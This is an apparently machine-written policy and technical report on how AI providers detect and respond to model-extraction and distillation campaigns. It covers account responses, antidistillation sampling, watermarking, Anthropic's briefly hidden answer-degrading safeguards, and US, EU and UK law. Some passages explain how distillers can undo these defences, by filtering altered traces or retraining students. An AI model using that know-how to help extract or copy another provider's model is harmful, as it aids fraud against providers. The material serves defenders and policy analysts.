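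## Acting on an alarm

After an alarm, the provider has to decide how to treat an account that may well belong to an honest customer. Severe responses hinder an extractor more, but they also do more damage when the alarm is wrong. Some responses also show the operators of an extraction campaign what triggers the detector.

### Responses from mildest to most severe

| Response | Cost to the extractor | Cost to a wrongly flagged customer | What the operator learns |
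|---|---|---|---|
| Watch longer | None | Some privacy, if staff keep or read more text | Nothing |
| Ask for verification | A real or purchased identity for each account | A delay, or lost access for someone without accepted documents | That the account may be under suspicion |
| Slow the account | Less data per day | Delays, and perhaps a product that fails at busy times | Little, if it looks like an ordinary usage limit |
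| Refuse the request | One answer | One failed task | Which prompts the detector catches |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Poorer training data | Poorer answers | As much as from a refusal, if the provider announces it |
| Alter the answer | Data that teaches a student less | Worse answers, often without knowing it | Nothing, unless the operator checks for it |
| Suspend the account | The account and any unused credit | Loss of the service and perhaps stored work | That the provider found this account |
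| Suspend the linked cluster | Many accounts at once | The same loss, possibly for a whole company | That the provider can link the accounts |

Watching longer makes sense when the evidence is weak or staff are close to finding the rest of a campaign. But at Alibaba's peak rate, one more day of watching would have allowed another 3 million exchanges.

Asking a customer for verification does not necessarily reveal an alarm, because providers also verify customers for other reasons, such as access to certain models. Slowing an account is a mild measure, but it does little against a campaign that uses many accounts. A cap of 100 requests a minute still allows 144,000 a day, while Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 requests each on their busiest day. To halve that average, the provider would have to limit each account to one request every 200 seconds, which is too few for most working products.

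Refusals give operators the fastest feedback, since they can try different prompts and see which ones get through. Charging for blocked requests makes this testing more expensive.

A provider that falls back to a weaker model still gives the customer an answer, but not the best one available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers that can trigger this fallback for several kinds of request, including distillation attempts. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model and the user sees a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose automatic fallback.

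The same document shows how fallback can worsen results for honest users. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. It scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards. On the hardest tasks in another programming test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, so a customer whose every request fell back would get much worse results. A distiller would see the same drop but would still be collecting answers from Opus, the main target of the campaigns Anthropic has reported.

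Suspending accounts one by one lets a campaign's operators compare the banned accounts with those still active and work out what gave them away. Suspending the whole cluster at once gives them less to compare and forces them to rebuild, but it can also cut off more innocent customers, such as ten in a 200-account cluster where 95% of the accounts belong to the campaign. The provider could instead suspend only the accounts with strong links and ask the rest to verify themselves.

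The hypothetical detector in the previous section was correct for 31% of the accounts it flagged. That might justify verification or a mild slowdown, but not suspension. Adding an independent payment signal raised the figure to 95%, which could justify suspension if a person reviews each case and appeals are quick.

### Altering answers to spoil them as training data

Researchers have developed ways to make a model's text less useful for training while keeping it useful to readers. The best known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced for reasoning traces in a 2025 paper of the same name.

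A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random from a set of weighted probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would make worse training data. The provider doesn't know which student model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

The provider first measures the proxy's error ℓ on a set of problems and calculates *g*, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters θ would increase the error fastest. It then makes a second copy of the proxy, shifted slightly in that direction. Each possible next token gets a score:

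Δ(token) = [log *p*(token; θ + ε*g*) − log *p*(token; θ)] / ε

Here *p* is the probability that the proxy gives the token and ε is the size of the shift. A positive score means that the damaged copy favours the token more than the original does, so training on the token would tend to push the proxy towards the damaged version. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*_T(token)/τ + λΔ(token))

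where *p*_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the usual randomness setting and λ is the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher normally writes "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40%, and τ is 1. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus", the weights become 0.6 and about 1.09 (0.4 × *e*), so the teacher writes "thus" 64% of the time. Either word reads naturally, but thousands of such choices can add up to poor training data.

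In tests, the teacher still solved 70% of mathematics problems, but students trained on its traces did worse than they would have without that training. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on students only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) puts the trade-off at roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher.

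The original method is slow because the proxy has to run for every token. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead train a small add-on to the teacher in advance. They use a proxy during training to find where imitation is most fragile. The add-on learns to change the teacher's choices there, mostly among tokens that were already likely, while other parts of the training keep the text close to what the teacher would otherwise have written.

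When the teacher model is in use, the add-on *A* changes its token scores from *z* to *z* + δ*A*. The defence is off when δ is 0 and fully applied when δ is 1, so a provider could leave it off for most customers and turn it up only for suspected accounts. In one speed test, a batch took 25.8 seconds without protection, 31.5 with the add-on and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling.

Dao and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Khilar also used. They then repeated the test with a distiller who filtered out suspicious traces before training.

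| Teacher's accuracy | Student, antidistillation sampling | Student, add-on | Student after filtering, antidistillation sampling | Student after filtering, add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 59.6% | 56.4% |
| About 84% | 55.7% | 50.8% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| About 79% | 50.4% | 47.3% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| About 65% | 38.6% | 34.2% | 41.3% | 44.6% |

The add-on does better when the distiller doesn't filter the traces, but filtering erases its advantage at the two strongest settings. Moving from the first row of the table to the third strengthens the defence, but the add-on's users lose about ten correct answers in every hundred. The student loses about eight, or fewer than five if the distiller filters the traces.

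Accuracy also doesn't measure some of the harm to readers. Dao and colleagues found antidistillation traces that reached the right answer through meaningless fragments or a sudden change of language. One example in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reads normally for a few sentences and then repeats a single character. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, 36 of the add-on's traces and 31 of antidistillation sampling's contained strictly valid reasoning. The check included no unaltered traces for comparison, but those numbers should worry customers who rely on the reasoning as well as the answer.

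A distiller can also repair much of the damage. Libon and colleagues point out that most tests assume an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the raw responses. Ordinary cleaning of the collected text raised the student's accuracy significantly. They argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries and distinct prompts the attacker has, and which features the API offers.

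Javaheri and colleagues gave the student models reinforcement learning after distillation. Students trained on mildly altered traces then caught up with students trained on clean ones, and did better than if they had skipped distillation. Altering the traces did lasting damage only at the strongest setting, which cut the teacher's performance by 86%. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% cut would probably be too much for a commercial service.

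These experiments used small models and mostly math problems, and they altered reasoning traces, which leading providers already hide. Those providers would have to alter summaries or final answers instead. Altering code could harm customers rather than distillers, because a serious distiller tests every program automatically and discards the failures, while a hurried customer may use a faulty one.

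### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark leaves the answer useful but can help the provider show later that another model trained on it. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described an influential design in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers see ordinary text, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

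*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

where *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones. A count of 140 gives a *z* of 5.7, which would occur by chance less than once in 100 million texts.

A student model trained on marked answers can pick up a faint preference for the same tokens. To look for it, the provider has the suspected model write a large amount of text and runs the same count. If 51% of the tokens are green, the provider needs 62,500 tokens in total to reach a *z* of 5, a score that would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. If only 50.5% are green, it needs 250,000. It must also remove repeated phrases so that it doesn't count the same coincidence many times.

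Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of test can work when as little as 5% of the student's training text carries the watermark, if the tester has the student's weights. The evidence is weaker if the tester has only API access or if less of the training text is watermarked. The watermark also needs text that can be worded in different ways, and exact code and equations often can't be. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing often destroys such patterns.

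A watermark could expose a company that buys transcripts and never queries the provider. It could also implicate an innocent company, because customers publish marked answers online and other developers collect web pages for training. Using a separate watermark key for suspected accounts would reduce this risk, since a match would point to text from those accounts. But the match still wouldn't show who passed the text on, and the provider can run the test only after the student model exists.

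### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried secretly weakening answers to requests about developing frontier language models. Its examples were pipelines for a model's initial training, systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the original system card, which instead listed distillation attempts among the subjects with visible safeguards.

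For the hidden category, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it wrote ("steering vectors"), and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On a service handling a billion requests a day, that would be 300,000. The methods could also go wrong. Anthropic said early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

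Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while holding others back. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, thought restricting these capabilities would slow science, including medical research that relies on AI.

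Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* raises the concern that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. A researcher couldn't tell whether a low score reflected the model's real ability or a hidden safeguard.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended the restriction by citing national security and its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models.

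In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said that visible safeguards must be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. Hidden safeguards, it said, could be narrower and produce very few false alarms. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers. Fable 5's other visible safeguards were already producing them. When a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a downgrade. The writer could report the downgrade because it was visible, and the question worked normally two days after the release.

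### Whether to alter answers in secret

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected malicious distillation. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as being to do this in high-confidence cases, without telling the user. If the provider altered answers for everyone flagged by the detector that is right 31% of the time, more than two innocent customers would get worse answers for every colluding account. With the second signal, about one affected account in 19 would be innocent.

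The agencies' advice doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's reversal, because the agencies want to target suspected extraction, whereas the hidden safeguards in Fable 5 could affect anyone who asked about certain subjects. Anthropic also may not have ruled out all secret measures. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Anthropic's coding tool, which showed the API silently adding made-up tool definitions to some sessions. They class this as a defence against distillation.

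Secrecy has an advantage because a banned operator switches accounts within minutes, whereas one who receives subtly poor answers may keep paying for them for weeks. But the agencies also report that distillers have sophisticated methods for checking answers for tampering, and Javaheri and colleagues show how further training can undo the damage. A small company whose account is wrongly flagged is less likely to run such checks. It can't appeal a decision it doesn't know about, and its own customers may act on the bad answers.

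Proxy resellers make this worse. If a reseller's account carries both extraction and requests from unrelated people, altering every answer harms all of those people. Some customers whose requests Moonshot relayed didn't know that Claude was answering them.

Secretly altering answers is therefore hard to justify on suspicion alone. It is easiest to justify when reviewers have tied an account to a campaign through several kinds of evidence, the account carries no innocent users' requests, and the provider would otherwise ban it. Even then, leaving out detail is safer than adding errors, because false answers can spread to people who never used the account. When the evidence is weaker, a visible fallback also makes the data less valuable, and it lets an honest customer complain.

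### Sharing indicators with other providers

Operators switch routes when a provider blocks them, so blocking a campaign can move it to another provider. If the first provider shares what it knows, the next can use that information to recognise the campaign.

Providers can share many of the details they use to link accounts, such as phone numbers, coded card numbers, network addresses and the names of shell companies. Some of these go out of date quickly, since a cloud company may reassign a network address to an innocent customer the next day. Prompt patterns can last longer, because a campaign may send the same instructions to several companies' models. Sharing prompt patterns could also reveal when a campaign splits its work between providers, as Zhipu did when it used Claude to grade answers it had taken from another company's model.

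Suppose one provider bans 500 accounts that all used an unusual grading template. It could send other providers the template and the hours when the accounts were active, without any customer's name or full prompt. A second provider that found the template in 80 new accounts could then check their payment details and look for linked accounts.

Companies can exchange this information directly, as Anthropic already does, or through an industry association. Governments can also pass on what they learn. According to the magazine Security Management, the White House planned in an April memo to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate their defences. The September advisory gives companies a common vocabulary by mapping the campaigns' methods, from first access to the removal of data, to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue (Edwards, 2026, *NSA, FBI &amp; CISA Issue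 Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*). Specific indicators still need a private channel, because the campaigns' operators read public advisories too.

Sharing indicators creates privacy risks even when the suspicion is correct, because it spreads personal and confidential details to more companies. Providers can limit the exposure by removing the customer's own text from a template before sending it, replacing card and phone numbers with codes, and deleting indicators after a set time. A short template may also match thousands of unrelated users of the same software library.

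A false accusation does more harm when providers share it. If a provider shared all 1,450 accounts flagged by the detector in the previous section, and other providers banned them without investigating, 1,000 innocent customers could lose access to every major model at once. One of them could be someone whose card a campaign had stolen. A second provider's ban might then look like independent confirmation, even though it was based on the same mistake.

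A provider that shares an indicator of suspected extraction should include its source, the reason for suspicion, a level of confidence and an expiry date. The receiving company should use the indicator to start an investigation, and find evidence in its own records before suspending anyone. When a customer wins an appeal, the provider that shared the indicator should send a correction to every company that received it.

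## What laws, standards and bills ask of providers

No law in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to explicitly require AI providers to look for extraction in their API traffic. The closest is a clause in the EU's AI Act that requires measures to detect certain attacks, but it covers only some uses of AI and does not apply yet. Other laws protect model weights, and official guidance recommends monitoring without requiring it. Two of the five American bills would punish companies that carry out extraction, while the other three deal with incident reports, information sharing and voluntary standards.

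| Law, standard or bill | What it does about extraction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Requires detection of some attacks on high-risk systems | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Sets out security measures, mainly for model parameters | Voluntary |
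| UK AI cyber security code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Call for controls against attacks through APIs | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Requires a published plan for securing unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Promises companies information and best practices | Issued April 2026; places no duties on companies |
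| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Recommends detection | Issued September 2026; not binding |
| H.R. 8283 | Would name and punish extractors and publish best practices | Approved in committee; not law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Would require reports of stolen weights | Proposed June 2026 |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Would protect companies that share information | Introduced July 2026 |
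| BLADE Act | Would name and punish extractors | Introduced August 2026 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would commission voluntary standards | Announced October 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their providers must adopt, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks". Security researchers use that term for attacks that reveal a model's training data or copy the model itself, which would include extraction. A company that sells a credit-scoring model to hundreds of brokers could therefore have to check whether one of them is reconstructing it through queries, as Tramèr and colleagues did with simple classifiers.

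The clause does much less to protect a general-purpose model. Suppose a recruitment company builds a hiring tool on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The tool is high-risk, so the duty normally falls on the recruitment company, which sees only its own users' requests. The model's maker sees the API traffic but doesn't become the provider of a high-risk system just because a customer builds one. The words "where appropriate" also leave the provider to judge how much detection it needs.

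These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

Article 55 applies directly to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the leading models. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

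It is unclear whether adequate protection includes monitoring for extraction. The Act's introductory text mentions "model theft" and the circumvention of safety measures, which supports a broad reading. A regulator could argue that a distilled copy may keep a model's dangerous abilities and lose its safeguards. But the examples of protection in the same passage are securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. A provider could reply that its security did not fail, because the distiller received only answers that the company had chosen to sell.

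The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that providers can follow to show they comply. Signatories of its safety and security chapter must decide which attackers to defend against and adopt suitable protections. Most of the detailed measures concern the model's parameters, and cover restricting access, encryption, and guarding against dishonest employees. The chapter also calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and gives the exfiltration of parameters as an example.

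One exemption shows that the code's purpose is far from commercial protection. A provider does not have to apply the security commitments to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, because a thief could download the better model instead. It doesn't help a company whose competitors want its model's answers for a particular skill.

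The GDPR, a different EU law, governs memorised personal data. It requires companies to protect personal data with security that suits the risk, and to report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of them. In December 2024 the board of EU data-protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, including through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A provider that wants to treat its model as anonymous therefore has to test how easily someone could extract data from it, as Nasr and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Such testing is different from continuously monitoring customers.

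### Voluntary standards and official advice

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, states that a developer who offers an API to outside customers must apply "appropriate controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API". It gives the example of limiting the rate of access, which makes the model harder to reverse-engineer. The standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard uses the word "shall", but it binds only companies that choose to follow it or promise a customer that they will.

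The example is weak against campaigns that spread their requests over thousands of accounts. The code's logging provisions are more useful to a defender, since they require operators to log what users do and recommend analysing the logs for anomalies and security breaches. A provider that took these provisions seriously would have the records needed to compare accounts, though one that did the minimum could point to its rate limit.

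Government advice to watch for extraction predates the recent campaigns. In April 2024, guidance from the NSA (2024) and six partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommended monitoring for "attempts to access or elicit data from the AI model" and for frequent or repetitive inputs. It also recommended configuring APIs to return only the data a task needs. The agencies wrote this mainly for organisations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, such as a hospital with its own copy, so it fits companies that sell access to millions of people less well.

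The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI is addressed to the right companies, and its first recommendation is comprehensive detection. But it is not legally binding, unlike the directives CISA can issue to civilian federal agencies. A government department could still copy its recommendations into a contract, and a shareholder suing a provider over a stolen capability could cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

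NSTM-4, the memorandum that Kratsios signed on 23 April, likewise leaves companies free to decide. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) quotes its four commitments, all of which are tasks for the government: the administration will tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors behind foreign distillation, help companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticises the memorandum for giving no detail on enforcement, but notes that it recognises distillation's legitimate uses, including in the development of open models.

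More detailed advice may come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes model extraction and some possible defences, but it isn't a detection standard. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

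NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes the ordinary exchange of outputs and techniques among developers of open models. The list of countries would also be hard to apply, because a provider usually learns where a campaign comes from late in its investigation, if at all. A detector built to the standard would therefore have to examine everyone. The bill would also create a roundtable of government and industry to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. Harrigan wants companies to be able to pick an "off-the-shelf set of standards".

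### State laws and incident reports

California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that describes their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". That wording does not cover extraction, because a distiller takes answers rather than weights, usually from a model that has already been released.

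The law's incident reports don't fill the gap, because unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. If a developer said in its framework that it tests all API traffic for extraction, the state could enforce that promise, even though the law doesn't require developers to make it.

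New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law, and its security provisions also concern model weights. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a federal bill whose House text is dated 23 June, would require developers of certain powerful models to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Reportable incidents include theft of model weights and attempted theft with a credible chance of success. The bill defines weights as parameters or other internal artifacts that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use" of a model. The single layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered would not be enough for any of these, and distillation produces new weights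 without obtaining the original ones.

The bill would cover extraction only if the Secretary added it by regulation. The Secretary could add other incidents that relate to serious harm to national security or public safety. Such a regulation is plausible because the government already describes industrial-scale distillation as a security threat.

The bill's seven-day reporting period runs from when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred. In OpenAI's July case, it might have started on 24 or 25 July, when the company saw 16,000 matching prompts. A report would then have been due around the end of the month, days after OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The period would not have started on 1 July, even though OpenAI later traced the activity to that date. The bill does not separately require developers to look for incidents, so a developer that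 never looked would have nothing to report.

Penalties would be up to $2 million for each violation, with every day of a continuing violation counting separately. In return, nobody could obtain a developer's reports under freedom-of-information law or use them as evidence in a case against the developer. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting rules or to respond to a risk to national security or public safety.

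### H.R. 8283

The most developed American proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the House on 15 April as H.R. 8283. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

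- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Because the purpose of the querying often can't be seen directly, the bill allows the government to infer it from circumstances such as "the volume, structure, pattern, coordination, or timing of the querying activity", a concentration on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development timeline. Anthropic used the same kinds of evidence when it compared MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. If the bill became law, a provider's logs could be used to help decide whether a foreign company faced sanctions, but the provider would have no duty to keep logs.

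The bill's definition would not cover some of the extraction described by Anthropic and others. It would not cover someone who extracts memorised phone numbers to sell them, because that person isn't training a model, and it expressly excludes training that complies with the owner's terms. The bill's penalties also apply only to foreign entities, so they would not reach an American company such as xAI, whose owner has testified that it partly distilled OpenAI's models.

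The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" is also very broad. It can be a company based in or controlled from China or Russia, or any foreign person who conducts a model extraction attack. As introduced, the bill would cover a German start-up that openly distilled an American model through one account in its own name, if the provider's terms forbade distillation. The terms of service would then largely determine who could face sanctions, which is why Maldonado wants the bill to concentrate on deliberate fraud.

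H.R. 8283 would place most of its duties on the government. Within 180 days, the government would have to complete an assessment identifying the foreign entities behind extraction attacks and the foreign resellers that knowingly supply accounts to get around location restrictions. A service would not count as such a reseller merely because it helps people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression. The assessment would also estimate the number of attempted attacks over two years and examine "the strengths and weaknesses of various detection approaches", which could produce the first official comparison of detectors. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would have to publish best practices for detecting, preventing and responding to extraction.

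Consultation would be voluntary for providers, and Commerce would set up a channel through which they could "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially share information" about attacks and resellers. A public list would name the attackers, but the government could not publish a provider's confidential information without that provider's express permission. Just Security describes the list and the yearly reports to Congress as a way to put on the public record evidence that now comes almost entirely from the targeted companies. The list and reports could show how much distillation contributed to particular Chinese models, which outsiders still can't measure.

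IAPS found that the bill does nothing to settle the antitrust and privacy questions that discourage companies from cooperating, and does not expressly allow agencies to share reports of attacks with each other. IAPS also wants at least five years of annual updates instead of three, because models change quickly. It also proposes extending the government's study of detection methods to prevention and response, since Commerce would have to publish advice on all three.

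The bill had not become law by mid-November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April, after an amendment moved the lead role from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that H.R. 8283 (2026) would cost $35 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money. Just Security reported in the spring that the bill might be added to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes.

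In June, Huizenga tried to add H.R. 8283 to the defence bill as a separate division, through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The full House had passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). But a House text of the defence bill dated 8 December (2026) has nine divisions, and none has H.R. 8283's title. Division E, where Huizenga's amendment would have gone, is a State Department bill. Related provisions could still be in one of the broader divisions. There is no sign that the full House voted on H.R. 8283 as a separate bill, and on 15 November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the federal government to pass it.

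### Antitrust law and information sharing

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Security cooperation is not automatically illegal, and courts would normally judge it under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Two providers that exchange coded numbers for the payment cards used in an extraction campaign learn little about each other's business and may stop a fraud. If they exchange lists of their heaviest users, or agree not to sell to any reseller, they could also be protecting their prices.

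A Just Security article argues that narrow sharing of information about distillation would probably hold up in court, but that lawyers would have to assess each case, and cautious ones will slow or limit the exchange. It cites an April Bloomberg report that sharing among Frontier Model Forum members remained limited for this reason. The article's author works at the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the government for guidance and supports legislation on the subject. The legal uncertainty is real, but it also gives companies an excuse if they don't want to help their competitors.

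There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said the law should not impede legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or help each other against threats. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

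The 2015 law's protection is an imperfect fit for extraction. It covers efforts to harm the security or confidentiality of information systems, and excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A campaign that uses stolen API keys would probably qualify. A company that opens an account honestly and then distils a model in breach of the provider's terms has a better argument that its conduct doesn't qualify. But it is uncertain whether the exclusion would apply even then, because API customers usually accept commercial terms rather than consumer ones.

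On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Latta and Whitesides proposed a more specific exemption in the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, or CATS Act (Senator Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill would let companies share information about AI security risks in good faith, as long as their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. They could share it through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum or the centres for AI security at NIST and the NSA. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption.

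The exclusive-purpose requirement would matter most when the information is commercially valuable. A template and a list of shell companies are plainly about security, but a competitor warned that a named business has doubled its usage and may be distilling also learns about a promising customer. Providers would have an incentive to share indicators without names, which would also be better for customers.

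The CATS Act goes beyond distillation and would also let companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, if they gave written notice first. Google, trade associations and several AI-safety groups endorsed the bill. The bill would allow companies to share information but wouldn't require them to, and a provider that didn't monitor its traffic would have little to share. An American antitrust exemption also couldn't override the GDPR, so a provider would still need a legal basis to share the personal data of people in Europe.

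### Punishing extractors

A provider can already sue a distiller for breach of contract, and two federal laws might support a stronger case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Using a stolen API key clearly violates it, but breaking the terms of a valid account is much less likely to, because the Supreme Court read the law narrowly in 2021. The Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits obtaining trade secrets by improper means, including misrepresentation, but it allows reverse engineering. A provider would also have to show that the answers it sells to the public reveal a trade secret.

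In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Maldonado writes that both laws are probably insufficient against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale. Even a provider with a strong case would have trouble collecting damages from a company in China with no American assets. IAPS proposes amending H.R. 8283 to treat extraction attacks as connected to significant trade-secret theft. This would help the government use a 2022 law that authorises sanctions against foreign thieves of American trade secrets.

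The US government can penalise foreign companies in two ways without waiting for a new law. It can add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means they generally need a licence to receive American technology. It can also impose financial sanctions, which are harsher because they freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that both would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

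H.R. 8283 would require officials to vote on adding extractors and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List, and would let the President decide whether to impose financial sanctions. As introduced, the bill limits the vote to attacks that take place after the government's first assessment, which gives companies a chance to stop. Sanctions could also cover earlier attacks. The assessment could take 180 days and the vote is due by day 210, so the first vote might cover only 30 days of activity.

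The BLADE Act, which Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced in August, appears stricter. According to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), the government would publish a list of the foreign entities behind illicit distillation, and Commerce would then impose export controls on them while the Treasury imposed financial sanctions. Just Security argues for keeping sanctions optional, because a President who can postpone or withdraw them can offer relief to a company that stops. Mandatory penalties are more predictable, but they remove that bargaining power and make a mistaken attribution more harmful.

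The United States added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 over alleged support for the Chinese military, but Anthropic still attributed a campaign to the company in the summer of 2026. The listing's licence requirement does little against an operator who already uses false names. It may mainly affect the company's other business, such as its access to American chips.

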